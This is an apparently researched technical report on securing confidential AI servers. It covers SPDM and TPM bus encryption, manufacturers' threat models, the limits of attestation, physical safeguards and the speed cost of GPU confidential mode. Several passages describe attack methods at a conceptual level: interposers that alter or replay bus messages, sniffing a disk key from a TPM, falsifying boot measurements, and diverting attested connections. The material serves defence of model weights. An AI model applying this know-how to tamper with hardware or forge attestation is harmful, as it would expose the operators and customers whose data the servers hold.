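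Everything before the key exchange crosses the bus in plaintext. CHIPS Alliance's *SPDM*, documentation from an open-source hardware group, marks the key exchange as "if supported". A device can therefore prove its identity and then communicate without encryption. An interposer could let the signed messages through and alter the ordinary commands that follow.

An interposer might also edit the capabilities message so that the device appears not to support sessions. The device later signs a hash of the conversation, so a BMC would detect the change if it checked the signature, but not if it skipped the check and fell back to plaintext.

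DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM Specification* (2025) defines the encryption. Each direction has its own key and IV. The sender numbers its messages from zero and combines each 64-bit number n with the IV to get a value that never repeats under the same key:

nonce = IV ⊕ n

The sender encrypts the message with AES-GCM or another approved algorithm and adds a message authentication code (MAC), normally 16 bytes long. The MAC covers both the session's readable header and the encrypted contents. When the two sides change keys, message numbering restarts at zero.

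The header shows the session's ID and the message's length, and the MCTP header shows which devices are communicating. The type of command is encrypted. The sender can add random padding to disguise the length, although a long run of large messages would still look like a firmware update.

If either end supports only MACs, the session is not encrypted, so an interposer can read the contents but can't change them without being detected. DMTF prohibits encryption without a MAC.

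### Why replay protection needs an extra check

On PCIe, a receiver accepts only the next message in sequence. MCTP doesn't guarantee that messages arrive in order, so the receiver needs help working out which sequence number to use. DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM over MCTP Binding Specification* (2025) has the sender include the lowest 16 bits of the number, while the receiver keeps track of the other 48.

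Suppose the BMC's message number 70,000 tells a device to restart. The message carries only the number 4,464, which is 70,000 − 65,536, and the device reconstructs the full number from it. If an interposer immediately sends a copy, the device gets 70,000 again and calculates the correct nonce, so the MAC matches.

To stop this replay, the device has to remember which numbers it has already accepted. DMTF recommends, but does not require, that receivers discard repeats. A device that ignored the recommendation could restart twice. A much later replay would fail anyway, because after another 65,536 messages the device would interpret 4,464 as 135,536, calculate a different nonce and reject the MAC.

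An interposer can also delay a message. DMTF recommends that the receiver keep the old key for ten seconds after a key change so that it can decrypt late messages. After that, the receiver can no longer decrypt messages encrypted with the old key.

### What changed in October 2025

DMTF produced two sets of specifications that month. One set, version 1.3, keeps the existing message format. In this set, *Secured Messages using SPDM* lets either side announce a limit on the number of messages it will process under one key. The default is 2<sup>64</sup>, which would last more than 500,000 years at a million messages per second, but a cautious manufacturer can choose a smaller number. The matching MCTP specification also lets a device end a session, which previously only the side that opened it could do, and explains how to match replies to requests.

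The 2.0 versions have a new header that older devices can't read. DMTF broke compatibility to support authorization, which lets a message include evidence that its sender is allowed to give a particular command. Without authorization, a device can tell from a session who is at the other end but not what that party is allowed to do.

The new format can also split a large message into numbered segments, each with its own encryption and MAC. The receiver checks every segment before reassembling the message. The length field is now four bytes, up from two in DMTF's 2024 version, so a single message is no longer limited to about 64 KB. According to DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0277*, the main 2.0 specification came out on December 8, 2025.

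Neither set requires sessions, and much of the traffic in the table above can't use them. SPDM over MCTP needs a device that can store keys and process MCTP messages. A basic I2C sensor and the small chip that reports a memory module's size can't do this. A reset wire carries only a voltage, so there is no message to encrypt. A processor reading its startup firmware from an SPI chip doesn't use MCTP either, so it has to rely on checking the firmware's signature.

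### A key exposed on the TPM's bus

A TPM stores keys and releases them only if the computer has started the expected software. The chip itself resists tampering, but a released key has to travel to the processor.

*TPM sniffing* describes how a security team, the Dolos group, exploited this on a laptop with an encrypted disk, a firmware password and restrictions on which software could start. The laptop booted into Windows without asking for a password, so the TPM released the disk key automatically. The team connected a logic analyzer to the SPI bus, recorded the key in plaintext and used it to decrypt a copy of the drive, without having to break the disk encryption or open the TPM.

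Attack equipment can be cheap. wolfSSL's *Hardware-Backed Security Using wolfTPM with SPDM*, a product page for encryption software, mentions attacks with a $5 Raspberry Pi Pico.

An AI server would have the same weakness if its TPM automatically released the key to a disk of model weights. The weights would be encrypted on the disk, in memory and on PCIe, but their key would cross the SPI bus in plaintext. A confidential virtual machine can avoid this by getting the key over an encrypted network connection after attestation, without using the TPM.

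One defense described in Secura's *TPM sniffing attacks against non-BitLocker targets* is to require a PIN or a USB key before startup. This stops a thief who doesn't know the PIN. It is less useful in a data center, where servers have to restart unattended. An interposer left in place could still record the disk encryption key after someone entered the PIN.

The standard defense is to encrypt the exchange between the processor and the TPM. The processor chooses a random value and encrypts it with the TPM's public key, and both sides use that value to derive session keys. Both sides add MACs to their messages, and the TPM encrypts any secret before sending it, so a passive interposer gets only ciphertext.

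As in SPDM, the processor has to check that the public key is genuine, or an active interposer could substitute its own. *TPM Security*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that this check is too complex to run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux therefore starts with a temporary key, which other software can verify once the system is running. If the check fails, an interposer is present and may already have obtained secrets used during startup.

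Linux developers had doubts about the kernel's encryption of TPM traffic. In an August 2025 email, Fenner, an engineer at Google, reported about 135 milliseconds of added delay and objected that an attacker could get around the protection by intercepting every request instead of just some. Sakkinen (2025), who maintains the kernel's TPM code, proposed in *[PATCH] tpm* turning the feature off by default while developers improved it. Reviewers agreed that September, so a customer can't assume that a Linux server encrypts its TPM traffic.

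### When the interposer changes the TPM's record

A TPM also records which software a computer starts. It stores the record in registers that software can add to but can't set directly. Each new measurement m changes a register R like this:

R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub>, m)

where H is a hash function. An attacker who injects an extra measurement therefore only spoils the record. Discarding the real measurements and sending false ones is much more useful, because the TPM then signs a report that describes trusted software while the server runs something else.

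*Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers* (2022), an Open Source Firmware Conference talk abstract, puts the equipment for such attacks at less than $30 and says that modular servers make them easier. *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from the Trusted Computing Group, which defines the TPM standard, notes that some servers already have programmable chips between the processor and the TPM. An attacker who took control of such a chip remotely could use it as an interposer without installing any hardware.

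The draft proposes an SPDM session between the processor and the TPM, with a processor key that depends on the firmware it started with. Its defenses cover several ways of falsifying the record:

- **Dropped messages:** If a command doesn't reach the TPM intact, software on the processor ends the session and disables its own key until the next restart.
- **A second TPM:** An attacker could send the real measurements to another TPM and false ones to the genuine one. To prevent this, the processor records the identity of the TPM it is using, and a remote computer checks that it is the right one.
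- **A forced reset:** An attacker could use the reset wire to clear the TPM's registers and then fill them with false measurements. Startup firmware therefore creates a special entry in the TPM and discards the key needed to create it again. A reset deletes the entry, and its absence reveals the attack.

The Trusted Computing Group prefers keeping the measurements inside the processor package, where they never cross the bus. Attestation of confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors already works this way. Attacks on a separate TPM therefore mainly threaten the operator's own checks on its servers and any disk keys stored in the TPM.

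### How widely servers use these sessions

SPDM sessions have broad industry support, at least in the specifications. Engineers from NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Dell, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise contributed to DMTF's specifications. The 2026 international standard for SPDM also includes secured messages over MCTP, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

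Products have been slower to follow. In July 2025, NVIDIA's network adapter documentation listed support for secured messages as available only "upon request" (*Secure Messages using SPDM*, 2025). As of June 2026, DMTF's *libspdm*, reference software that manufacturers can build on, listed support for secured messages only up to version 1.2, which dates from 2024. wolfSSL supports SPDM sessions on two families of TPM. Trusted Computing Group's draft includes a stopgap for servers that don't support SPDM sessions.

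None of this shows what share of installed servers encrypt their management traffic. Since support is optional and NVIDIA's customers had to ask for it on network adapters in 2025, it is safer to assume that a given management bus is unencrypted unless the supplier can show otherwise.

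## What do manufacturers promise about physical attacks, and what is left to the operator?

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD each publish a threat model that lists the attacks a product should withstand. All three promise protection against a malicious hypervisor, but their promises differ on interposers on the memory bus. A confidential AI server often combines NVIDIA GPUs with Intel or AMD processors, so its customers have to read two threat models together.

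### The threat models side by side

NVIDIA makes the broadest promise. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as one of three goals for confidential GPUs. They explain that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory must not be able to leak data or code. Replay is also in scope, but denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks" are not.

But the processor, not the GPU, encrypts DDR memory, and the same paper leaves that job to the processor's manufacturer. NVIDIA's goal for DDR therefore depends on Intel and AMD, and neither company shares it. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP covers an attacker who analyzes memory chips offline, but excludes attacks on the DDR bus while a virtual machine is running.

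| Attack on system memory | NVIDIA | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a module and reading it elsewhere | Left to the processor | Encryption protects the data | In scope |
| Recording the bus of a running server | In scope, but left to the processor | Partly protected; TEE.fail out of scope | TEE.fail out of scope |
| Replaying old contents over the bus | Replay in scope, but with a defense only for GPU traffic | Not protected | Out of scope |

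AMD's position on recording used to be less clear than the table suggests. When AMD declined to fix TEE.fail, it cited a list of threats in the 2020 white paper. The list has two entries for physical attacks, offline analysis of memory and "active DRAM corruption" on a live bus. A passive interposer does neither, because it records from a running server and changes nothing.

Another AMD document, *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021), suggested that encryption would stop a passive interposer. It promises "strong protection" against "DRAM interface snooping", recommends encrypting all memory in data centers with limited physical security, and assumes that an attacker may have physical access to the memory chips. The paper covers SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, but both encrypt memory deterministically. Before 2025, a customer could reasonably have concluded from these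 documents that recording the bus would reveal nothing useful.

### Where "basic" ends and "sophisticated" begins

Nertney and Mandakolathur don't define "basic" or "sophisticated". The dividing line could be the chip package, so that tapping wires on a circuit board is basic and opening a chip is sophisticated. This would match NVIDIA's decision not to encrypt GPU memory inside the package. It would also make every memory interposer in the published experiments a basic attack, and current Intel and AMD servers don't fully protect against those.

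The line between basic and sophisticated attacks could instead depend on equipment. PCIe analyzers are common, while NVLink analyzers are probably hard to obtain, according to NVIDIA's reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*. But equipment gets cheaper, as memory interposers did between 2019 and 2026. De Meulemeester and colleagues published DDRop's circuit diagrams, board files and firmware, so other attackers don't have to repeat the design work. If the line depends on equipment cost, an attack can go from sophisticated to basic without any change to the server.

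Hopper's NVLink is unencrypted and its wires are outside the package, so an interposer on them would be basic by the first test. NVIDIA still sells the eight-GPU mode as a confidential one. The forum reply calls this an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand. A customer can't tell from the word "basic" which connections NVIDIA protects, and has to ask about each one.

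### Why manufacturers exclude the memory bus

AMD argues in a 2020 white paper that attacks on a live memory bus are very complex and need considerable local access and resources. Performance is another reason to limit protection against these attacks, and Intel removed the integrity tree from SGX partly for that reason.

Asad and colleagues add that SEV-SNP was designed to stop attackers who use software. An attacker can exploit a hypervisor bug remotely on many servers at once, whereas someone has to install an interposer by hand in each server. They consider physical defense a separate and much more expensive task for whoever houses the hardware, and they see TEE.fail and Battering RAM as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

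The cost argument no longer holds, since a DDR5 interposer is now cheaper than many memory modules. The performance argument still holds. Whether the access argument holds depends on whom the customer is worried about.

### Why critics object

Schneier accepts that the attacks need physical access but says secure enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly that. Some of the manufacturers' material supports him. Kaplan and colleagues write that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data center could not access a customer's data. In *SEV-SNP Overview*, AMD's Singh recommends the technology for any situation in which "the hosting environment cannot be trusted". In the same presentation, however, Singh promises physical protection only against offline attacks.

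Similar claims appear in the press. VentureBeat writes that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin encrypts every bus, so customers can verify their security cryptographically instead of relying on a contract with the cloud provider. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* quotes the news site Ars Technica as saying that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all promise that nobody can view or alter confidential data.

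Physical access may also be easier to get than the manufacturers imply. An attacker needs only one short visit to install DDRop. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to get that visit:

- A technician, system administrator or contractor already has access to the server racks.
- Someone adds an interposer, or swaps in a modified memory module, while the server is in transit or being set up.
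- Law enforcement or another authority compels the hosting company to give access.

Background checks on staff help with the first of these but do nothing about the third, because the company itself would be cooperating.

The critics are right that some of the marketing claims more protection than the threat models cover, but the technology still protects against a compromised hypervisor and against other customers. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP's threat model treats whoever runs the hypervisor as untrusted and whoever guards the hardware as trusted, though the two are usually the same company. This makes sense if the customer fears a software break-in or one dishonest administrator without access to the racks, but much less if the customer fears the company as a whole.

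### A lab that owns its servers and a lab that rents them

Suppose two AI labs run the same model on identical servers. One owns the servers and guards the building, while the other rents its servers from a cloud company.

The first lab can follow the manufacturers' advice. After Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their devices physically, according to SecurityWeek. The lab's main concerns are visiting technicians, dishonest employees and tampered deliveries. TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's privileged software as well as an interposer, so the lab can make these attacks harder by separating physical access from software administration. If the people who open servers can't administer the hypervisor, and the hypervisor's administrators can't enter the server room, an attacker would need help from both groups or a separate way to break into the software.

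The second lab can't divide the work this way, because the cloud company employs both groups. The Hacker News reports that Intel advises such customers to choose a cloud provider with "independent physical security". If that means a separate company guards the hardware, an attack by the provider would require the two companies to cooperate. But the customer would have to confirm that the guards are independent and that the provider's staff can't get past them.

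A lab can also put its own servers in someone else's building, where it controls the hypervisor but not who can physically reach the machines. The building's staff could install an interposer, but they would still need access to the server's software to carry out TEE.fail or DDRop as the researchers did.

Owning the servers also helps against forged attestation. The first lab can record each chip's identity when it arrives and later reject reports from any other chip, so an attacker can't use a key stolen from some other server to impersonate one of the lab's servers. A tenant could ask its provider for a similar list, but would have to trust the provider to list only servers that it guards properly.

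### What a remote customer can check

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two rounds of attestation. The operator checks the hardware before starting the hypervisor, and the customer should then run a separate check on the confidential virtual machine. A customer who doesn't trust the operator can rely only on the second check.

| What the customer wants to know | Does attestation show it? |
|---|---|
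| Whether the processor and GPU are genuine and which firmware they run | Yes |
| Which software the virtual machine started with | Yes |
| Whether an AMD server has ciphertext hiding on and checked for memory aliases at startup | Yes |
| Whether an AMD server has the December 2025 fix for its security processor | Yes, through a bit in the platform information |
| Which integrity mode an Intel TDX server uses | Not stated in Intel's April 2026 paper |
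| Whether there is an interposer on PCIe, NVLink or the memory bus | No |
| Who has opened the server since it was installed | No |
| Which building the server is in | No |

A manufacturer can let customers see whether a server has an improvement, as AMD did by assigning a bit to its December 2025 fix. Customers can then refuse to send secrets to a server without the fix.

Intel's technical paper explains both TDX integrity modes but doesn't say whether an attestation report distinguishes them. This matters because DDRop could corrupt other customers' virtual machines only in logical integrity mode, which is the default. A customer who needs the stronger mode should ask Intel, because they would have to take a provider's assurance on trust.

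Customers should also check that their GPU is in full confidential mode, because NVIDIA has a developer mode that keeps encryption on but gives access to performance counters that confidential mode normally disables.

Even a correct report on the GPU's firmware only identifies the firmware and doesn't show whether it works as NVIDIA describes. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the system is hard for outside researchers to examine because it is proprietary and detailed specifications are scarce.

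VentureBeat cites a study by the market research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 84% of organizations reported difficulty validating attestation. In the same study, 18% used confidential computing in production and another 57% were running pilots.

The answers marked "yes" also depend on physical security. TEE.fail and DDRop both led to forged attestation reports. An attacker could forge a report on their own server and then pose as the customer's provider. Attestation is meant to let a customer trust a remote server without trusting the people around it, but a valid report is good evidence only if nobody has tampered with the server that signed it.

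### Physical safeguards

Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as ways to secure servers in a data center. An isolated network makes it harder for an outsider to take over the BMC and, through it, the rest of the server. Restricted entry and vetted technicians limit who can install an interposer.

Access control has to cover every visit, because an attacker can install DDRop in one. Vetting makes a dishonest technician less likely, and the operator can also require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server. The cloud provider would normally choose both, so a tenant with valuable weights might ask for one to be its own representative.

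**Inspection** is most useful after delivery and after each repair. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware manufacturers provide ways to detect meaningful changes made during shipping. But attestation can't reveal an added interposer, so someone has to look for one, which means checking 32 sockets in a server with 32 memory modules. A board between a module and its socket should be visible, but a modified module or a rogue retimer could look exactly like the original. To guard against those, the lab would have to rely on a trusted supplier and sealed transport.

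**Tamper detection**, such as numbered seals or a switch under the cover, can show that someone has opened a server and that it needs inspection. If the BMC stores the record of openings, the operator may be able to change it, so a tenant would need the alarm to go to someone other than the operator.

Tamper protection inside a chip makes the chip harder to attack directly, but wouldn't detect an interposer on the wires outside. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reported that AMD was building such protection into the back of the silicon, apparently for its Versal programmable chips rather than its server processors.

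Attestation doesn't provide **proof of location**, which would help a customer confirm that its data goes to the guarded building. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. In a diversion attack, the customer checks a report from a genuine server but sends encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

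A customer can estimate a server's location by timing how long it takes to sign and return a challenge. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a server that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometers away. Each extra millisecond the customer allows for signing adds another 150 kilometers to that limit. Timing could expose an attacker who uses a stolen key in another country, but it couldn't distinguish two buildings in the same city. A malicious machine close to the genuine server could also relay the challenge to it with little delay. Nor would timing reveal an interposer inside the right building.

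There is little public evidence of how widely AI data centers use these safeguards. Asad and colleagues write that cloud providers run background checks and audit access, but they give no figures and don't single out AI servers. The IDC study measured the use of confidential computing and did not cover who can open the servers. A tenant therefore needs evidence from its own provider, such as visitor logs, inspection records and a contractual right to send an independent inspector.

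## How much speed do the protections cost?

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's own calculations. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300 in this mode ran large matrix multiplications, the main work of a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips, and its size depends heavily on the software. Published results for Blackwell GPUs range from almost no loss of speed to more than half.

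### Three benchmarks from 2026

Two of the three benchmarks come from work cited earlier, one by Asad and Grunseid and the other by Verma and Drean. The third comes from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026).

| | Asad and Grunseid | Verma and Drean | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Up to eight B200s | Up to eight B300s or H200s | One H100 in Google's cloud |
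| Software for running models | SGLang, vLLM | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | Not named |
| Software for training | Megatron | NeMo AutoModel | No training tests |
| What stayed the same | Server, disks and model files | GPUs, software, model and workload | Type of rented machine |
| Runs per result | Mostly one, but five for the main result | Generally one | Three in the tests of maximum load |

All three compared confidential virtual machines under Intel's TDX with ordinary ones. Their results therefore include the slowdown from both the GPU's confidential mode and TDX's memory encryption, which Intel says can delay memory access. None of the servers checked memory for freshness, which would have slowed them further.

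Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and conclude that confidential inference (running a trained model) is fast enough for commercial use. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which has a similar interest in customers accepting the slowdown because it runs all its models in confidential mode. Their results are much less favorable, though. Wang and colleagues work for Anonym, part of Mozilla, and don't promote a product in their paper.

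Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of about 1–3% in well-configured inference and 30–40% in some default configurations. Training steps on eight GPUs took 11–13% longer with 16-bit numbers, close to the 10–13% in their summary. Training steps with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer, a figure missing from the summary.

Verma and Drean found that training throughput fell by 18–32%. In inference, the delay between tokens (words or parts of words) grew by about 1% to 118%. Delay and throughput give different percentages for the same slowdown, since a step that takes twice as long increases delay by 100% but reduces throughput by 50%.

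In tests by Wang and colleagues, confidential mode slowed the model Mistral-7B from 1,459 tokens per second to 1,239, a loss of 15.0%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 994 to 820, a loss of 17.5%. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode.

A modest loss of speed can cause long waits when a server is near its limit. With 32 requests in progress, the confidential server had already reached its maximum for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and users typically waited 21 seconds for the first token, compared with 3 seconds on the ordinary server. Wang and colleagues didn't measure what the hardware was doing, so their results don't show the cause.

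### 181 commands, or one

The processor controls a GPU by submitting commands, most of which start a small program called a kernel. A language model produces one token per request at each step, and a step can require hundreds of kernels. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the time per submission on a B200 from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

They then timed a program that imitates one step of a 36-layer model, with 181 submissions. The expected extra time is

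181 × 12 µs = 2,172 µs

or about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured difference was larger, at 3.7 milliseconds, so 12 µs is best treated as a minimum. Asad and Grunseid do this too, and they measured about 31 µs per submission when eight GPUs worked together in confidential mode.

Software can avoid most of this cost with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU work that the processor starts with a single command. Combining the whole step into one graph gave these results:

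| How the processor submits the step | Normal | Confidential | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate submissions | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs (140%) |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs (4%) |

The GPU does the same calculations either way, so nearly all of the penalty came from the number of submissions.

Real inference software usually can't put everything into one graph. vLLM, for example, splits the graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 submissions per step. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model on vLLM with eight requests at a time, the protections raised the time per step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The extra 2.28 milliseconds is close to the 2.22 milliseconds that 185 submissions would add at 12 µs each. Encryption and decryption took up only 0.5% of processor time, so the cipher did not cause the slowdown.

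### Waiting for small copies

Yin and Wang reach a different conclusion about vLLM. They work for Phala, a confidential-computing company, and used servers provided by Supermicro. On a B300 with a 27-billion-parameter model and 128 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 26%. Almost all the extra time went into 1,138 small copies to the GPU, which averaged 1,389 µs each instead of 32 µs. They reject slower command submission as the cause.

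Each explanation may be right for its own tests. Asad and Grunseid's steps normally took less than 5 milliseconds, so 2 extra milliseconds made a large difference. Yin and Wang's steps took more than 20 milliseconds, which probably gave the processor time to submit commands while the GPU was still busy.

The new tokens also have to be copied from the GPU to the processor after each step. Normally the processor prepares the next step while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer and the processor has to wait for it, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid attribute a 34–39% loss with unmodified SGLang to this wait.

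One solution is to have a separate thread do the waiting so that the main program can continue. With this and other changes, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of less than 1% in most single-GPU tests and 6.5% in the worst case. They used a much larger model for these tests than for the unmodified version, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But they also report that the changes cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

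Yin and Wang tried a simpler solution, a vLLM setting that stops the software from overlapping one step with the next:

| vLLM setting | Normal | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Steps overlap (default) | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 tokens per second |
| Steps don't overlap | 4,153 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

The setting recovered 57% of the lost speed. With overlap turned off on both servers, the confidential one was only about 1% slower, so little of the loss was unavoidable. The rest of the gap came from giving up the overlap, which slows an ordinary server too.

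These differences explain much of the range in Verma and Drean's results. The increase of about 1% came from TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA has adapted to confidential mode, and the increases above 100% came from vLLM, which had no such changes. Speculative decoding, in which the software predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, needs more exchanges between processor and GPU, and it raised the single-GPU penalty on Blackwell from 21–26% to about 70%.

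### How much is encryption?

Encryption has a clearer effect on large transfers. Yin and Wang copied data to a B300 at 55 GB per second normally and 11 GB per second in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on a B200. One processor core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, and NVIDIA's software used only about one core at a time for each GPU.

This limit is partly due to software design. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB per second by running several programs at once, each with its own connection to the GPU. When they turned off the processor's AES instructions, the combined speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second, so fast encryption is essential. But turning off only the widest of these instructions reduced the speed by only 3.4%, which suggests that the cipher was not the main bottleneck.

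Loading a model with a trillion one-byte weights onto eight B300 GPUs would send 125 GB to each. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured, the transfer would take about 11 seconds with encryption instead of 2 without it, if the processors could encrypt for all eight GPUs at once. This delay occurs only when the model loads.

Poor loading software can cause a far larger slowdown. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model, while a loader they designed for confidential mode took 8.4 seconds. They call this a 34-fold slowdown, but both measurements are from confidential mode, so the comparison is between two loaders. At 11 GB per second, the transfer alone would take about 6 seconds.

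### Traffic between GPUs

When a model runs on several GPUs, confidential mode also slows the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid found that a short write from one B200 to another took 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs. The speed of an all-reduce, the operation that adds up partial results from all the GPUs, fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. That is a 16% drop, although their paper reports 10%.

Verma and Drean's results cast doubt on attributing the whole slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, yet each small exchange between H200s took 9–13 µs longer in confidential mode, almost as much as the 10–15 µs added on Blackwell. Training on H200s also lost 18–32% of its throughput. Much of the delay therefore probably comes from setting up each exchange rather than from encrypting the link. The loss of multicast also leaves Blackwell GPUs with more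 work to do.

The slowdown also depends on the type of training. Verma and Drean tested fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model. The protections reduced throughput by 18–21% when fine-tuning updated all the weights, and by 30–32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less calculation per step but almost as much coordination, so the fixed delays make up more of the total time.

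Encryption in the NVLink hardware is still much faster than encrypting every message separately. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied training on four GPUs that had to encrypt and authenticate each message whenever it left a package. Training steps took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL.

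Customers can reduce the traffic by dividing a model among fewer GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's main inference test, using four GPUs instead of eight cut the loss from about 3% to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput. This saves money only if the provider can rent out the other four. NVIDIA's confidential container software doesn't allow that, but Yin and Wang started two confidential virtual machines with four GPUs each on the same B300 server.

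### Why larger batches can help or hurt

Inference software processes several requests together in a batch. In Verma and Drean's tests of vLLM on eight B300s, the protections increased the delay between tokens by 118% with one short request and by 49% with 32 long ones. The percentage fell because the protections added about the same amount of time to each step, while the GPUs had more work to do in it.

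NVIDIA's benchmark on B300s shows nearly the opposite. With short prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% at four simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128, then fell to 4.6% at 256. NVIDIA used a version of SGLang that avoids most of the fixed costs, so traffic between GPUs, which grows with the batch, probably accounted for more of the remaining loss. Asad and Grunseid saw a similar pattern on eight B200s, with no measurable loss up to eight requests and a 5.4% loss at both 64 and 128.

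Answer length had an even larger effect. In one series of tests by Asad and Grunseid, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Reading the prompt requires a lot of traffic between GPUs, and a long answer spreads the resulting slowdown over more tokens.

NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but its results range from 92.5% to 99%. The ordinary server it used for comparison ran without symmetric memory, an option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so a fully tuned ordinary server might have had a larger lead.

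### What direct PCIe encryption could remove

Asad and colleagues explain that direct transfer under TDISP and IDE removes the bounce-buffer copies and the software encryption they require. Large transfers should become much faster, and the processor might no longer have to wait for small copies. If the network card also supports TDISP, it could exchange data directly with the GPU, which would help models that run on several servers.

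The effect on command submission is harder to predict. Verma and Drean found that most of the extra delay came from setup work before the encryption, so faster encryption alone wouldn't remove that delay. They don't know why the setup takes so long. Direct PCIe encryption also wouldn't restore multicast or change the slowdown from encrypting NVLink and system memory.

Well-tuned inference on a single GPU has only about 1% more speed to gain. Customers who move a lot of data or can't adapt their software would benefit most. Verma and Drean point out that having to adapt software at all departs from NVIDIA's promise that existing programs will run unchanged in confidential mode.

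None of these benchmarks tested direct PCIe encryption, because the software wasn't ready. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, proposed Linux code for AMD's version that February, the second of four planned phases. The third phase would add direct access to private memory. In October, *CVM-Store* (2026), a design for secure storage, described TDISP as not yet widely available in commercial products.
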